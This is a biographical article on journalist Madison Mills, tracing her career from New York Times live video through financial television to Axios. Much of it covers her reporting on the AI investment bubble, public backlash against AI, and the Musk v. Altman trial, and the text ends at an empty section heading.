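# Madison Mills: career in financial journalism and reporting on AI at Axios

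## Education, early video journalism and financial television

Madison Mills, who has also worked under the name Mady Mills, is an American journalist who covers artificial intelligence for Axios, a US news company. She joined in June 2025 to write Axios Markets, its daily newsletter on financial markets. Since February 2026 she has co-written Axios AI+, its weekday newsletter on AI, with Ina Fried, the chief technology correspondent. Before Axios she worked mostly on camera, first in political video and then in financial television.

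Newsletters are a large part of Axios's business and reportedly brought in more than half of its revenue around the time of its sale to Cox, according to Michigan Public's *Axios agrees to sell to Cox for $525 million in cash*. Their format is regular enough that one issue gives a fair idea of the rest. *Single-payer shock poll* (Allen, 2026), an October issue of the Axios AM newsletter, began with a word count (1,492) and a reading time (5½ minutes). The lead item, headed "1 big thing", gave the main finding of a health care poll, explained what it could mean for the midterm elections under "Why it matters", and listed the percentages under "By the numbers". Allen signs the newsletter, but a credit in the text shows that his colleague Margaret Talev wrote the item. Similarly, Mills did not necessarily write every item in an issue that carries her name.

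Axios Markets had 600,000 subscribers under Mills, according to *Madison Mills*, HumanX's speaker biography for a 2026 AI conference. Axios advertises AI+ as a source of "scoops and insights on the technologies shaping our lives". AI+ goes out Monday through Thursday, according to the notes for *Everyone is Covering AI*, an Authentically Speaking podcast episode with Mills.

Most public information about Mills's earlier career comes from speaker biographies and from hiring notices that Chris Roush wrote for the business-journalism site Talking Biz News. Both tend to repeat what the speaker or employer supplies. The employers and job titles they list are usually right, but their praise deserves less weight. Her Axios author page lists her stories but has no biography.

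### The New York Times and New York Magazine

Mills graduated from the University of Southern California, where she attended the Annenberg School for Communication and Journalism on a full scholarship, according to her 2022 speaker biography for Advertising Week, a marketing-industry conference. The biography does not give her graduation year. Neither it nor the hiring notices mention training in finance or economics, so she seems to have learned about markets on the job some years later.

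Mills's first recorded job was at The New York Times, where she was a video journalist during the 2016 presidential election on the team for Facebook Live, the social network's livestreaming service, then about a year old. Roush (2023), in *Yahoo Finance hires Bloomberg’s Mills as on-air host*, wrote that she covered politics and breaking news and went live from the field four to six times a day on the newspaper's social accounts. At that rate, a reporter is on air every couple of hours and has to find stories and explain them live, with little chance to edit.

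The Times was still working out what live video was for. Digiday's *One month in*, an account of the project's first weeks in 2016, described a newsroom learning from BuzzFeed, which had drawn millions of viewers by stretching rubber bands around a watermelon until it exploded. The stunt was suspenseful, and viewers could join at any point and still follow it. The same was true of a Times stream in which the reporter Elisabeth Rosenthal showed a young man turning himself in to the police. The Times had also decided that a live video did not need an accompanying article, and was planning stand-alone series, including walks through New York City parks. A video journalist on this team therefore did more than illustrate the newspaper's stories.

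By late December 2016, the Times had passed 100 million views for its Facebook Live videos, helped by presidential politics and celebrity interviews, according to a Reuters report that ran as Fortune's *New York Times Got a Huge Number of Views on Facebook Live* (2016). The total covers everything the paper streamed, and no publicly available count separates out Mills's share. The company hoped some viewers would become subscribers. On election day, the Times was one of more than a dozen media companies with live streams on Facebook, alongside ABC News, NowThis and The Washington Post, according to Nieman Lab's *Live video is taking center stage on Election Day* (2016), published that morning.

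Mills next worked at New York Magazine. Roush writes that she covered gender and politics for The Cut, the magazine's site aimed mainly at women, while Advertising Week describes her as a host and video producer. The two descriptions are compatible if she made videos on those subjects. Her main credit from the period is a documentary that followed a group of teenage girls as they recovered after surviving the February 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, in which a gunman killed 17 people.

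Both Roush and Advertising Week call the documentary "award-winning", but neither names the award or gives the film's title. The credit places her at the magazine in 2018 or later. Unlike the Facebook streams, the documentary involved following the same few people over time and then editing the footage.

### Bloomberg

Mills moved into financial news at Bloomberg, the financial data and media company, though her work there also included general news. In 2022 she was an anchor and correspondent for Bloomberg Quicktake, the company's streaming news service. Her Advertising Week biography from that year says she covered live breaking news and special events, including the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of business and political leaders in Davos and the Cannes advertising festival. The interviewees it lists are the US government infectious disease expert Anthony Fauci, Vice President Kamala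 Harris, Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg and the wellness author Deepak Chopra. The absence of bankers and fund managers suggests she was more a general news anchor than a markets specialist, although a marketing conference may have had its own reasons for choosing those names.

When Mills left Bloomberg News in August 2023, Roush described her as a reporter and anchor there who co-hosted a daily markets show and reported for Bloomberg Originals, which makes longer video features. In *Axios hires Mills as senior markets reporter*, Roush (2025) wrote that she had covered daily market moves and the "macro environment", meaning economy-wide forces such as inflation and interest rates. He added that for two years she anchored a daily live show on Bloomberg's "OTT" (over-the-top) platform, which delivers video over the internet without a cable subscription.

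Roush wrote that the show served "early stage investors". Because it ran on a free streaming service, he probably meant people who are new to investing rather than venture investors who put money into very young companies, but he does not name the program, so this is hard to confirm. Mills's two years on the daily live show were her longest recorded stretch of financial work before Yahoo Finance. Neither Roush nor Advertising Week mentions AI in describing her time at Bloomberg.

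### Yahoo Finance and "Catalysts"

Yahoo Finance, the markets news and data site, hired Mills in August 2023 as an on-air host and multimedia reporter. She reported daily from the New York Stock Exchange and later co-anchored "Catalysts", a live weekday show, with Seana Smith. A reporter at the exchange supplies one part of a program, usually a short account of which shares are moving and why, while an anchor presents the whole program, introducing stories, questioning guests, reading out prices as they change and linking subjects so that viewers can follow.

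"Catalysts" aired at 10 a.m., half an hour after the New York exchanges open. Its premise was that a move in one stock affects others, and the hosts promised to trace the "chain reactions". HumanX's biography credits Mills with anchoring "primetime shows" at Yahoo Finance and Bloomberg, though "Catalysts" was a morning show.

According to a timed rundown that Yahoo Finance attached to one undated episode, the hosts spent the first 14 minutes on the day's "big three" stories. They then spent about nine minutes on market prices and heavily searched stocks, five on how shares in small companies had done over the past year, and almost 11 on a rally in technology stocks, before closing with takeaways. The hosts discussed whether Arm, which designs the basic architecture of many processors, could threaten the chipmakers AMD and Nvidia, an example of the show's premise of using news about one company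 to raise questions about its rivals.

Nvidia is also where AI enters Mills's record. The company designs most of the chips that developers use to train and run AI models, so by 2024 investors treated its share price as a gauge of how much they believed in the technology. The podcast feed of Yahoo Finance's *Catalysts* has dated summaries of the show from that summer, and Nvidia features in five consecutive episodes:

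- On June 20, 2024 the show led with Nvidia having become the most valuable company in the United States, next to new figures on jobless claims.
- The next day's summary already referred to "Nvidia's fall from grace".
- On June 24 the subject was its valuation, meaning whether the share price made sense given the profits investors expected.
- On June 25 it was the stock's "historic slide", alongside weak signals from consumers.
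- On June 26 the hosts turned to what Nvidia's swings meant for the broader market.

The last of those questions matters even to people who own no Nvidia shares. The main US stock indexes weight companies by market value, so a fall in the largest company's stock pulls down the index, and the retirement funds that track it, unless enough other stocks rise. On June 27 the show discussed Micron, which makes memory chips. The July 1 summary included the question "will AI lead again?", with "AI" now referring to a whole group of stocks.

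These are the earliest dated items on AI that can be tied to Mills, but only loosely. The feed has titles and one-line summaries but no transcripts. It lists Smith and Mills as the hosts of each episode without showing who handled which segment, so none of the phrases can be attributed to Mills. Another episode may be older. Yahoo Finance summarized it as Nvidia's results clearing the way for AI stocks to rise, with "supply risks ahead", and named the same two hosts. The summary is undated, but the feed's latest episode is from July 23, 2024, and Nvidia reported results in February and May of that year, so the episode probably came before the June run.

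AI was one of several recurring topics on the show rather than a beat. Six of the 25 episodes in the feed between June 17 and July 23 have Nvidia or AI in their titles or summaries. None of the summaries mentions technology companies' spending on data centers, which later became a large part of Mills's coverage. The presidential race came up far more often. Of the 18 episodes starting June 27, the day of the first debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, 15 mention the campaign in their titles or summaries, through Biden's withdrawal and Harris's effort to secure the nomination. The show also covered interest rates, hiring data and Boeing's legal troubles. As expected of a daily markets show, the hosts discussed AI when it moved prices and turned to other topics when those did.

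Mills stayed on "Catalysts" well after the podcast feed ended. When Roush reported on June 19, 2025, that Axios had hired her to write about the same markets in a newsletter, he described her as still the show's anchor.

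## Writing the Axios Markets newsletter, 2025 to 2026

Axios advertised the job in May 2025 and announced on June 19 that it had hired Mills. According to the advertisement, which Roush reprinted in *Axios seeks a senior markets reporter* (2025), the new reporter would write and produce one of the company's largest newsletters. The reporter would also explain stocks, bonds, currencies and commodities to professional readers, make charts, analyze breaking news and contribute market items to other Axios newsletters. Applicants needed contacts among traders, fund managers and analysts, and a belief in "Smart Brevity", Axios's name for its terse house style. The starting salary was $155,000 to $180,000.

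The job advertisement asked for experience writing about markets and did not mention AI. Mills had spent most of her career on camera, so the move to writing was a bigger change for her than the subject. Roush reported her title as senior markets reporter.

Within two weeks, Mills had the lead story in Axios AM. Her piece in the June 30, 2025, issue described the previous Friday on Wall Street. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, dropped when President Trump ended trade talks with Canada, but investors dismissed the news within an hour and the index closed at a record. Mills's explanation was that prices already reflected better news on trade than people had expected. On July 7, she introduced herself to readers of Axios Markets, saying she was covering everything from why stocks "refuse to go down" to why investors were ignoring the risks from tariffs. She invited readers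 to "nerd out on markets" with her. She did not mention AI either, though it soon became a large part of her explanation for why stocks weren't falling.

Mills always covered other subjects as well. One Axios AM item compared forecasts from Goldman Sachs and Bank of America. The banks disagreed about the economy, but both advised clients not to worry about tariffs. When gold passed $4,000 an ounce, she wrote in Axios AM that its rise alongside record share prices troubled some market insiders, because investors usually buy gold when they are nervous.

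### Why AI became a markets story

According to figures Mills used in September 2025, seven large companies tied to AI made up 35% of the S&P 500's value. If someone put $100 into a fund tracking the index, $35 went into those seven companies, whether or not the investor had any view on AI.

The economy showed a similar pattern. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an August Axios column, reported that investment in software and information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 25% in the first half of 2025, while the whole economy grew at 1.2%. The column also said that a few companies were outspending all American consumers, which is wrong if taken literally, since consumer spending makes up roughly two-thirds of the US economy. The defensible claim, which Mills made in September, is that technology investment was rising so fast that it added more to economic growth than consumer spending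 did.

These figures led to the argument that AI was in a bubble, meaning that AI companies' share prices and spending had risen beyond what their future profits could justify. Axios' *For AI and stock bubbles, the party has to stop sometime*, published on August 6, made an early version of this argument, citing weak growth outside data centers and share prices far above historical norms. Bob Elliott, chief investment officer at Unlimited Funds, argued that AI spending alone could not sustain company earnings and that productivity would have to rise across the economy.

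Others thought the same spending was supporting the economy. Axios's *The AI boom isn't going anywhere* (2025) quoted Joe Davis, Vanguard's chief economist, who said growth would have been substantially weaker without it. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell rejected the idea that lower interest rates would feed a bubble, saying that companies build data centers because of long-run expectations and pay little attention to rates. His argument is more convincing for companies spending their own cash than for those that have to borrow. It is unconfirmed whether Mills wrote these two stories, so they are better read as Axios's coverage than as hers.

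### "Too big to fail"

In the lead item of her September 15 *Axios Markets* newsletter, Mills (2025) called Wall Street's bet on AI "too big to fail". The phrase usually refers to banks that a government would have to rescue, but Mills meant that the markets and the economy now depended on AI delivering what its promoters had promised.

Mills wrote that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tesla provided more than 40% of Nvidia's revenue by buying its chips. She argued that if their AI spending did not pay off, they had enough free cash flow, the money left over after running costs and investment, to cut back and protect their profits. Nvidia could then lose 40% of its sales. Because Nvidia made up 7% of the S&P 500 and 3% of the global stock market, the loss would spread well beyond its own shareholders.

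The 40% is a maximum, since it assumes that all five customers stop buying. If they halved their orders, Nvidia would lose about 20% of its sales. A 40% fall in Nvidia's shares would directly take a little under 3% off the S&P 500. The larger danger is that investors would sell the other AI companies at the same time.

One of Mills's figures looks too high. In September 2025, she wrote that the companies had already put more than $400 billion into AI that year. But in the May 5, 2026 issue of Axios PM, she cited a Goldman Sachs estimate of $700 billion for 2026, double the previous year's total, which implies about $350 billion for all of 2025. The estimates may cover different companies, or the September figure may have been a forecast for the full year.

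Mills cited a March McKinsey report as evidence that AI was not yet paying off. It found that 71% of companies were using generative AI, but that 80% of those saw no "tangible" effect on earnings. By these figures, only about one company in seven saw such a gain. Mike Treacy, a risk executive at Apex Fintech Solutions, told her that investors would not question AI unless stocks fell.

But Mills also noted that new technologies take time to spread, and cited her colleague Ina Fried's reporting that Google, Microsoft and Meta were starting to earn real revenue from AI. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told her that Oracle's strong results showed AI could deliver profits across the market, but within three months investors were treating Oracle as a warning.

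In the issue's next item, Alessio de Longis of the fund manager Invesco saw plenty of evidence that the economy was slowing, and said AI companies' earnings were masking weakness elsewhere. Stocks usually fall before a recession, but Kristina Hooper of the investment firm Man Group said AI companies made up so much of the market's value that the market as a whole had not fallen.

### Circular financing

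On September 22, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI just days after pledging $5 billion* (2025). Critics called such deals circular. Nvidia gives money to OpenAI, OpenAI builds data centers, and the data centers run on Nvidia's chips, so some of the money returns to Nvidia as sales. Rising sales, which investors normally read as evidence of demand, are weaker evidence when the seller has helped fund the buyer.

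Axios' *Nvidia's $100B OpenAI investment fuels AI bubble fears* (2025) covered the dispute three days later. Mills may have written the story, which reuses her 40% figure, but this is unconfirmed. On Bloomberg Television, Jay Goldberg of Seaport Global Securities had compared the deal to parents co-signing a first mortgage. Goldberg had the lowest price target for Nvidia of any analyst Bloomberg tracked. Max Kettner of HSBC saw no problem because Nvidia could stop if spending went too far.

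Kettner's answer addresses Nvidia's future investments but not the data centers that customers have already built. Existing construction caused the harm in the example Axios chose, in which the network equipment maker Cisco lent money to telecom companies in the 1990s and they built too much. Nvidia told the research firm Bernstein that OpenAI would not use the investment to buy Nvidia's products directly. But if Nvidia's cash covers other expenses, OpenAI has more of its own money to spend on chips.

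Nvidia has since done more of this kind of financing. Mills contributed reporting to Axios' July story *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026), which also covered Nvidia's investment in Safe Superintelligence, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's start-up. On August 10, Axios Closer (2026), another Axios newsletter, led with a half-trillion-dollar plan by Nvidia and large Wall Street firms to finance Nvidia's customers. Bringing in outside lenders makes the financing less circular, but it also exposes more institutions to losses if the customers cannot pay.

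### Debt and Oracle

In September Mills had described technology companies that could pay for AI with their own cash and stop when they liked. By December several were borrowing heavily. Companies including Meta, Google and Oracle had issued $121 billion of investment-grade bonds during 2025, up from $17 billion the year before, according to Bank of America figures in Axios' *Tech giants swing from AI darlings to debt doubts* (2025). Anuj Kapur, chief executive of the software company CloudBees, called it "the 1998 moment". The dot-com crash began in 2000, so even if the comparison holds, the boom could continue for some time.

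Mills may also have written that story. In February, Axios' *Oracle to raise $50 billion as AI debt piles up* (2026) credited her with recent reporting on the same subject. She had found that yields on large technology companies' bonds had climbed and trading in credit default swaps had surged. A yield is the return investors get for holding a bond, and it rises when they want more compensation for risk. A credit default swap works like insurance against a borrower failing to pay. Heavy trading in swaps shows that investors are thinking about default, though not that they expect it.

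Oracle's shares fell 5.4% on December 17 after the Financial Times reported that Blue Owl Capital, a large backer of AI projects, had withdrawn from talks about investing in an Oracle data center in Michigan. Oracle said the financing was on schedule and did not involve Blue Owl. Bloomberg's *Oracle-Blue Owl Decoupling Rattles Markets Ahead of Debt Deluge* (2025) also described the project as largely going to plan without Oracle's usual partner, and concluded that even a slight hint of trouble at a data center could scare investors.

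Mills's newsletter led with Oracle the next morning. The web version, Axios' *Why Oracle keeps sparking AI-bubble fears* (2025), compared Oracle and CoreWeave, another data center company, to people running up credit card debt to keep up with richer friends while counting on a windfall from OpenAI. The two main sources disagreed about how far the trouble would spread. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist who had long warned of a bubble, heard "clanging bells" and expected investors to reassess the risk of other AI companies too. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thought the bubble had always been limited to Oracle, CoreWeave and to some extent OpenAI, and he welcomed its deflation as a sign that the market was becoming more rational.

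The day's prices fit both accounts. CoreWeave fell 7.1%, further than Oracle, as Luria's view would suggest, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index also lost 1.8%. By early February, Oracle was planning to raise $50 billion more and, according to Axios, was scrambling to supply the computing capacity it had promised to OpenAI and Meta.

### The bulls' replies

Axios Markets, Mills's newsletter, published its fullest answer to the bubble argument on December 22, in an item that listed five risks and how bulls, investors who expect prices to rise, responded to each. Mills probably wrote the item, since it credits no colleague.

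- **Share prices are too high.** Nvidia traded at 23 times its earnings, while Cisco had traded at 140 times before the dot-com crash.
- **Demand for AI will not appear.** ChatGPT had just reached a record 800 million weekly users.
- **Companies are building too many data centers.** Local officials and state lawmakers would limit construction, which Jeffrey Favuzza of the investment bank Jefferies called healthy.
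- **They are spending too much.** The top companies were putting about two-thirds of their cash flow into AI infrastructure, but Vivek Arya of Bank of America said the money had previously been "just collecting dust".
- **AI will never make money.** OpenAI would probably introduce advertising, and was trying to sell more to businesses.

Mills wrote sarcastically ("Wrong!", "Great news!") to make the point that bulls could turn any bad news into good. For example, they could see local opposition to data centers as a safeguard against overbuilding. Four days earlier, officials' refusal to fast-track approvals in Michigan had appeared in the Oracle story as a possible cause of delay, and so as a reason to worry.

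The comparison with Cisco is the strongest of the replies, but it depends on Nvidia's earnings not falling. If its profits fell by 40% and its share price stayed the same, its price-to-earnings ratio would rise from 23 to about 38. The ChatGPT figure shows that people wanted the product, but not that they would pay enough to cover its cost.

Even if AI succeeds, its investors may not make money. The November 26 issue of Axios Markets, whose author is unconfirmed, illustrated this with the US shale boom. New drilling methods made the country the world's largest oil and gas producer, but many shale investors lost heavily when oil prices collapsed in late 2014. Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia, quoted in Axios' *"Bubble" misses AI's capacity for change, investors say*, said that AI surpassed the internet, mobile phones and cloud computing. He may well be right about the technology,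 but that would not guarantee investors a return.

Share prices have since moved sharply in both directions. In February 2026 a record 35% of fund managers told Bank of America that companies were overspending on AI, according to Axios' *Investors are falling out of love with AI* (2026). Two months later the Nasdaq 100 rose nearly 10% in about two weeks, a rally that Axios' *The AI trade is back on* (2026) linked partly to better models and to a tripling of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026) reported that a fund that tracks chipmakers hit a record on June 22 and then lost 20% in less than a month. Intel fell by about a third over that period, but on August 10 it was still up more than 160% for the year.

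Doubts about AI had also changed by June. According to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026), AI agents had made early skepticism about the technology look outdated, and companies were instead worried about the cost of using it everywhere. Mills returned to the question of spending in May, after changing jobs. The web version of her story, Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026), warned that the financial system depended on investments that might never pay off and that most investors could not see the full cost.

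Mills wrote her last Markets issue on February 6, 2026, during a sell-off in technology stocks and bitcoin. The lead item was about why Wall Street was "just not that into AI". She told readers in the issue that she was leaving to become a senior AI reporter and that Emily Peck would return to the newsletter the following Monday. She called the move another sign that the stock market had become "intrinsically linked with AI".

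## Covering AI full time for Axios AI+

Axios made the move official on February 9, 2026, according to *Mills to cover AI for Axios* (Roush, 2026). As a senior AI reporter, Mills joined Fried and two technology policy reporters, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi. Judging by their titles, none of the three specialized in finance, so Mills brought financial reporting experience that the team lacked.

Jim VandeHei, Axios's chief executive, had named AI's effects on "business, society and work" as one of three once-in-a-generation changes the company would concentrate on. He promised blunt coverage of the good and the bad, and called AI technologies "the story of our generation". Roush quotes VandeHei on the company's priorities, not on why it chose Mills, but her months of explaining what AI spending meant for the stock market fit those priorities well.

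Emily Peck took over Axios Markets. She had co-written the newsletter before Mills arrived and had covered the economy and public policy for Axios since 2022 (Roush, 2026, *Peck returns to Axios Markets newsletter*). Axios had advertised for a markets writer the year before, but therefore didn't have to this time.

### Who writes AI+

Mills opened the October 2 issue of AI+, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), by greeting fellow viewers of the reality show "Big Brother", whose season had just ended. She and Fried both signed the 1,250-word issue, but Mills wrote none of the three leading items. Curi wrote about the influence of elite researchers inside AI companies. Fried interviewed Bernadette Meehan, head of the foundation that runs Wikipedia, about an 8% fall in the site's page views. Zachary Basu wrote about President Trump and the AI industry.

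Six days later they switched roles, with Fried writing the greeting for Fried and Mills (2026), *Longevity meets AI*, and Mills writing the lead item. Readers therefore can't tell from the greeting who reported the news below it.

Other items have no byline. In the Axios AI+ issue of May 19, 2026, which Mills introduced, the lead story on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has no separate credit. The lead can be checked against Mills's Axios author page, which lists the web version among her own stories. The issue then has an item on a reputation poll, a list of links to other outlets' reporting called "Training data", and a light item about New York billionaires quarreling with their mayor. It closes by thanking Megan Morrone for editing and Matt Piper for copy editing.

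So an uncredited lead in an issue that Mills introduced may well be hers, but that is a guess unless her name or her author page backs it up. Her author page lists both of the May stories discussed next but doesn't show co-authors, so it is unconfirmed whether she shared either byline.

Mills had nine stories on Axios in the eight days from May 14 to May 21, according to the site's late-May list of her work and a slightly earlier one. Four take about a minute or less to read, including one on OpenAI bringing its coding tool Codex to phones and another on the researcher Andrej Karpathy joining Anthropic. Two more are local editions, for Seattle and Oregon, on the growing backlash against AI.

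### Public opinion as a financial risk

Axios published Mills' national story on that backlash, *An AI hate wave is here*, on May 17, 2026. It opens with a graduation speech in which Gloria Caulfield, a Florida real estate executive, called AI the next Industrial Revolution and the crowd booed.

She then cited several polls. Gallup had found that only 18% of Americans aged 14 to 29 felt hopeful about AI. In an Economist/YouGov poll released that week, more than 70% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. In other YouGov surveys, the share of respondents with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years.

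These polls measured different things. Someone can want AI to develop more slowly and still like using it, and a young person who doesn't feel hopeful may feel curious or indifferent. The three-year YouGov trend is the best evidence for a "wave", because it is the only one of these figures that shows opinion changing over time. The small gap between the parties suggests that politicians of either party could gain by opposing the industry.

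Mills then asked, as a markets reporter would, how public dislike could cost AI companies money. She answered that it could limit their supply of compute, the processing power they need to train models and answer users' questions. Compute comes from data centers, which need local approval, and residents were fighting them. According to Heatmap Pro, a data service she cited, developers canceled a record number of data centers in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance.

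Mills used banks' notes to investors for the last step of her argument, which connected canceled data centers to share prices. Morgan Stanley's analysts wrote that public pushback was becoming "a binding constraint". Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were "sapping confidence" among investors, though in December Jeffrey Favuzza, also of Jefferies, had called limits on construction healthy. Both views can be right, because a few cancellations protect the owners of existing data centers from a glut, while many could stop AI companies from growing as fast as their share prices imply.

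It is hard to tell from the story how close the industry was to that second situation. A record number of cancellations could still be a small share of what companies were building, and Mills didn't give the number or the computing capacity involved. Developers also drop projects for other reasons, such as a lack of power or financing.

Mills also cited counterevidence from Stanford, whose figures showed that the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. This suggests that the hostility is partly American, but the Stanford and Gallup figures aren't directly comparable. The Stanford question is about whether benefits outweigh harms, while Gallup's is about how people feel, and the Stanford figures stop before 2026.

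A later survey supports her argument about data centers better than it supports the headline. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) surveyed 1,320 US adult citizens in June and July. Opposition to a data center near home had risen 12 percentage points in four months, to 61%. But the share who expected AI to affect the country badly over the next ten years was 39%, statistically unchanged since the spring. The steady view of AI may make little difference to investors, since the companies need the data centers.

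Mills also asked people in the industry about the backlash. Executives at several frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, had told Axios in earlier conversations that the negative opinions surprised them. Rahul Vohra, who runs the AI email company Superhuman Mail, answered, "We don't really see that." His customers, though, have chosen to pay for an AI product and are unlikely to be the people who boo at graduations.

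The executives saw AI as being as inevitable as the internet was. Avriel Epps of the University of California, Riverside, accepted that AI was here to stay, but not that it had to enter every part of life or replace people. Arun Bahl, chief executive of the AI company Aloe, similarly said that people have a choice. Aloe sells models that it describes as trustworthy, so he has a commercial reason to want customers to choose.

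### The Musk trial

The day after that story, a jury ended the AI industry's largest trial up to that point. Musk, who helped fund OpenAI when it was a nonprofit, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its co-founder Greg Brockman and Microsoft. He argued that OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission by accepting billions of dollars from Microsoft and creating a for-profit arm. The jurors unanimously found that he had sued after the statute of limitations expired.

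They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Ray Seilie, a trial attorney, told Axios that the case left open the main question of how freely a nonprofit can restructure after making commitments to donors and the public. Musk said he would appeal.

Axios published Mills's analysis, *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026), the next day. She argued that the evidence had damaged trust in AI companies whatever the verdict, because it showed leaders who had promised to build AI for humanity fighting over power and money. In 2017 OpenAI executives told Musk by email that they worried he "could become a dictator", and he later suggested folding the company into Tesla. When the board briefly removed Altman in 2023, he pleaded by text to attend its meetings, and OpenAI discussed a merger with its rival Anthropic.

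Two critics of the industry drew broader lessons from the trial. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group, said the motive was power, not love of humanity. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer at Mozilla, said there was still a choice between AI as public infrastructure and AI as products that lock people in. Both were already arguing for limits on the big AI companies or alternatives to them, so their reactions don't show that the trial changed anyone's mind.

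Semafor's *Everyone lost in Musk v. Altman* had made much the same argument before the verdict, when bettors on the prediction market Kalshi gave Musk a nearly 20% chance of winning, down from 58% at the start. It also contained the good objection that the charity Musk said OpenAI's leaders had stolen now has far more resources than when he left, because OpenAI created a for-profit company whose shares are worth tens of billions of dollars.

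The case that the industry won, or at least that OpenAI did, is even stronger in financial terms. Mills used a typical source for a markets reporter, PitchBook, which supplies investors with data on private companies. Its analyst Harrison Rolfes told Axios that a victory for Musk could have forced Altman out again, as in 2023. With the verdict, OpenAI could keep expanding without the immediate threat of Musk using the courts to change it. Mills accepted that Altman had come out on "stronger footing".

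"The entire AI industry" is also too broad. Musk owns an AI company, xAI, so the industry was on both sides of the case, and the story mentions Anthropic and Google DeepMind only in passing. The same newsletter's second item, on the Axios Harris Poll of corporate reputations, suggests that the public distinguishes between these companies, since Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th among the 100 most visible brands in America. In addition, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, which seems to conflict with the lead item's claim that public trust was "nosediving".

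Mills had no poll taken after the trial. The web version of her story adds that AI had lower public approval than the war in Iran or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the US deportation agency. That shows AI was already unpopular, but not that the courtroom evidence made it more so. Her claim is plausible as a prediction, and the embarrassing documents are real, but the effect on public opinion is the least supported part of the story.

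### The business of AI

Mills kept writing about companies' finances after changing beats. On May 20, the day after the trial story, she published one piece on Nvidia's earnings, which she took as a sign that demand for AI was "still roaring", and another on whether readers should invest in the expected stock market listings of the largest AI companies.

From June onward, her role in business stories is harder to determine. The Axios AM newsletter credits the June 6 story "Revenge of the AI bubble" to Basu. Mills is credited as a contributor to Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026), a June 24 story about whether companies would keep paying extra for the most advanced models.

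One source in that story was Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, whom Mills had quoted in her "too big to fail" newsletter nine months earlier. Singh said demand for compute still exceeded supply by at least five times, and perhaps ten. He thought a fall in the price of compute could hurt makers of memory chips such as Micron, but would if anything help hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, because they spend so much on it. But hyperscalers such as Microsoft and Amazon also rent compute to other companies, and a lower price would reduce that income, so whether they gained would depend on how much compute they used themselves.

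Three June issues of AI+ that Mills introduced reflect similar interests, although it is unconfirmed whether she wrote their lead items. The June 10, 2026 issue led with Anthropic's release of a public version of a model that, less than three months earlier, the company had considered too disruptive for all but a handful of organizations. Much of the item was about price. Subscribers could use the model for 14 days, then would have to buy usage credits on top of their subscriptions. Credits pass on to customers the cost of heavy use, which a flat subscription hides.

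The June 25, 2026 issue of Axios AI+ led with AI agents, which carry out tasks users delegate to them. In the greeting, Mills told readers that the only thing her sources wanted to talk about that week was when Anthropic's most powerful models would come back online.

Five days later, the Axios AI+ issue of June 30, 2026 led with Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, who said AI executives may have been wrong to predict mass job losses. The item noted that several of those executives had softened their warnings just as OpenAI and Anthropic were rumored to be preparing to go public. A company about to do so has an obvious interest in sounding less threatening, but the executives could also have changed their minds because the losses had not arrived, and it's impossible to tell which from the timing alone.

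### Interviews and events

Mills's new job also drew on her years as an anchor. On October 5 she interviewed Bryan Johnson, a technology founder known for his "Don't Die" campaign to extend human life, for "The Axios Show". Her article on the interview led AI+ three days later.

Johnson takes 30 pills a day and said he had collected 4.2 billion data points about his body in five years, more than any person could make sense of. He thought AI could help interpret the data, but said he would never trust his health to it because current systems are "brilliant and dumb". He is also training AI agents on his own personality as a possible way to continue after his body fails, though not the one he prefers. Johnson has an incurable autoimmune disease and hopes to live another 30 years so that future AI can cure it.

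Mills asked Johnson whether he was comfortable with a few AI chief executives deciding humanity's future. He is in group chats with some of them. Johnson avoided a yes or no by asking whether anyone at any point in history could have been comfortable with the people in charge. He also said no human knew enough to predict utopia or extinction. Mills described his perspective on AI and health as "tested and well-honed", which is generous because Johnson has tested his routine only on himself. Mills acknowledged that the routine might not lengthen his life.

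She has moderated at least one sponsored event. On April 6, she and Morrone led a roundtable in San Francisco on AI in the workplace. Cox Business and RapidScale paid for the event, and Cox also owns Axios. In its write-up, Axios put the sponsor's remarks under a separate label.

Most of the other speakers worked for companies that sell AI tools or training, and some of their figures were close to advertising. Greg Hart, chief executive of the online course provider Coursera, said 91% of people who took a course there saw their salary rise, which means little unless we know how many would have had a raise anyway. Tim McDonough of Automation Anywhere said companies spent most on coding tools and AI assistants, both of which help individuals work faster. Vanessa Parli of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI doubted that employers had enough incentive to keep those workers from being overwhelmed.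 Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the AI company Imbue, said work with AI was more efficient but "so much busier and more chaotic".

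## Reporting safety warnings from inside AI companies

On February 13, 2026, four days after Axios announced her new job, Mills appeared on *Good Morning America* to explain why an Anthropic safety researcher had quit. She discussed the researcher's viral post, according to the caption to the segment, *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026). The caption presents her as a reporter explaining the post rather than as someone who shared its alarm.

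Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* had almost certainly covered the same departure the day before. An OpenAI researcher had also left that week over ethical concerns, and OpenAI had broken up a team meant to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity. Most people at the companies still expected to steer the technology without great damage. The story is on Mills's subject, but no byline or credit connects her to it.

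### Jacob Coxon's resignation

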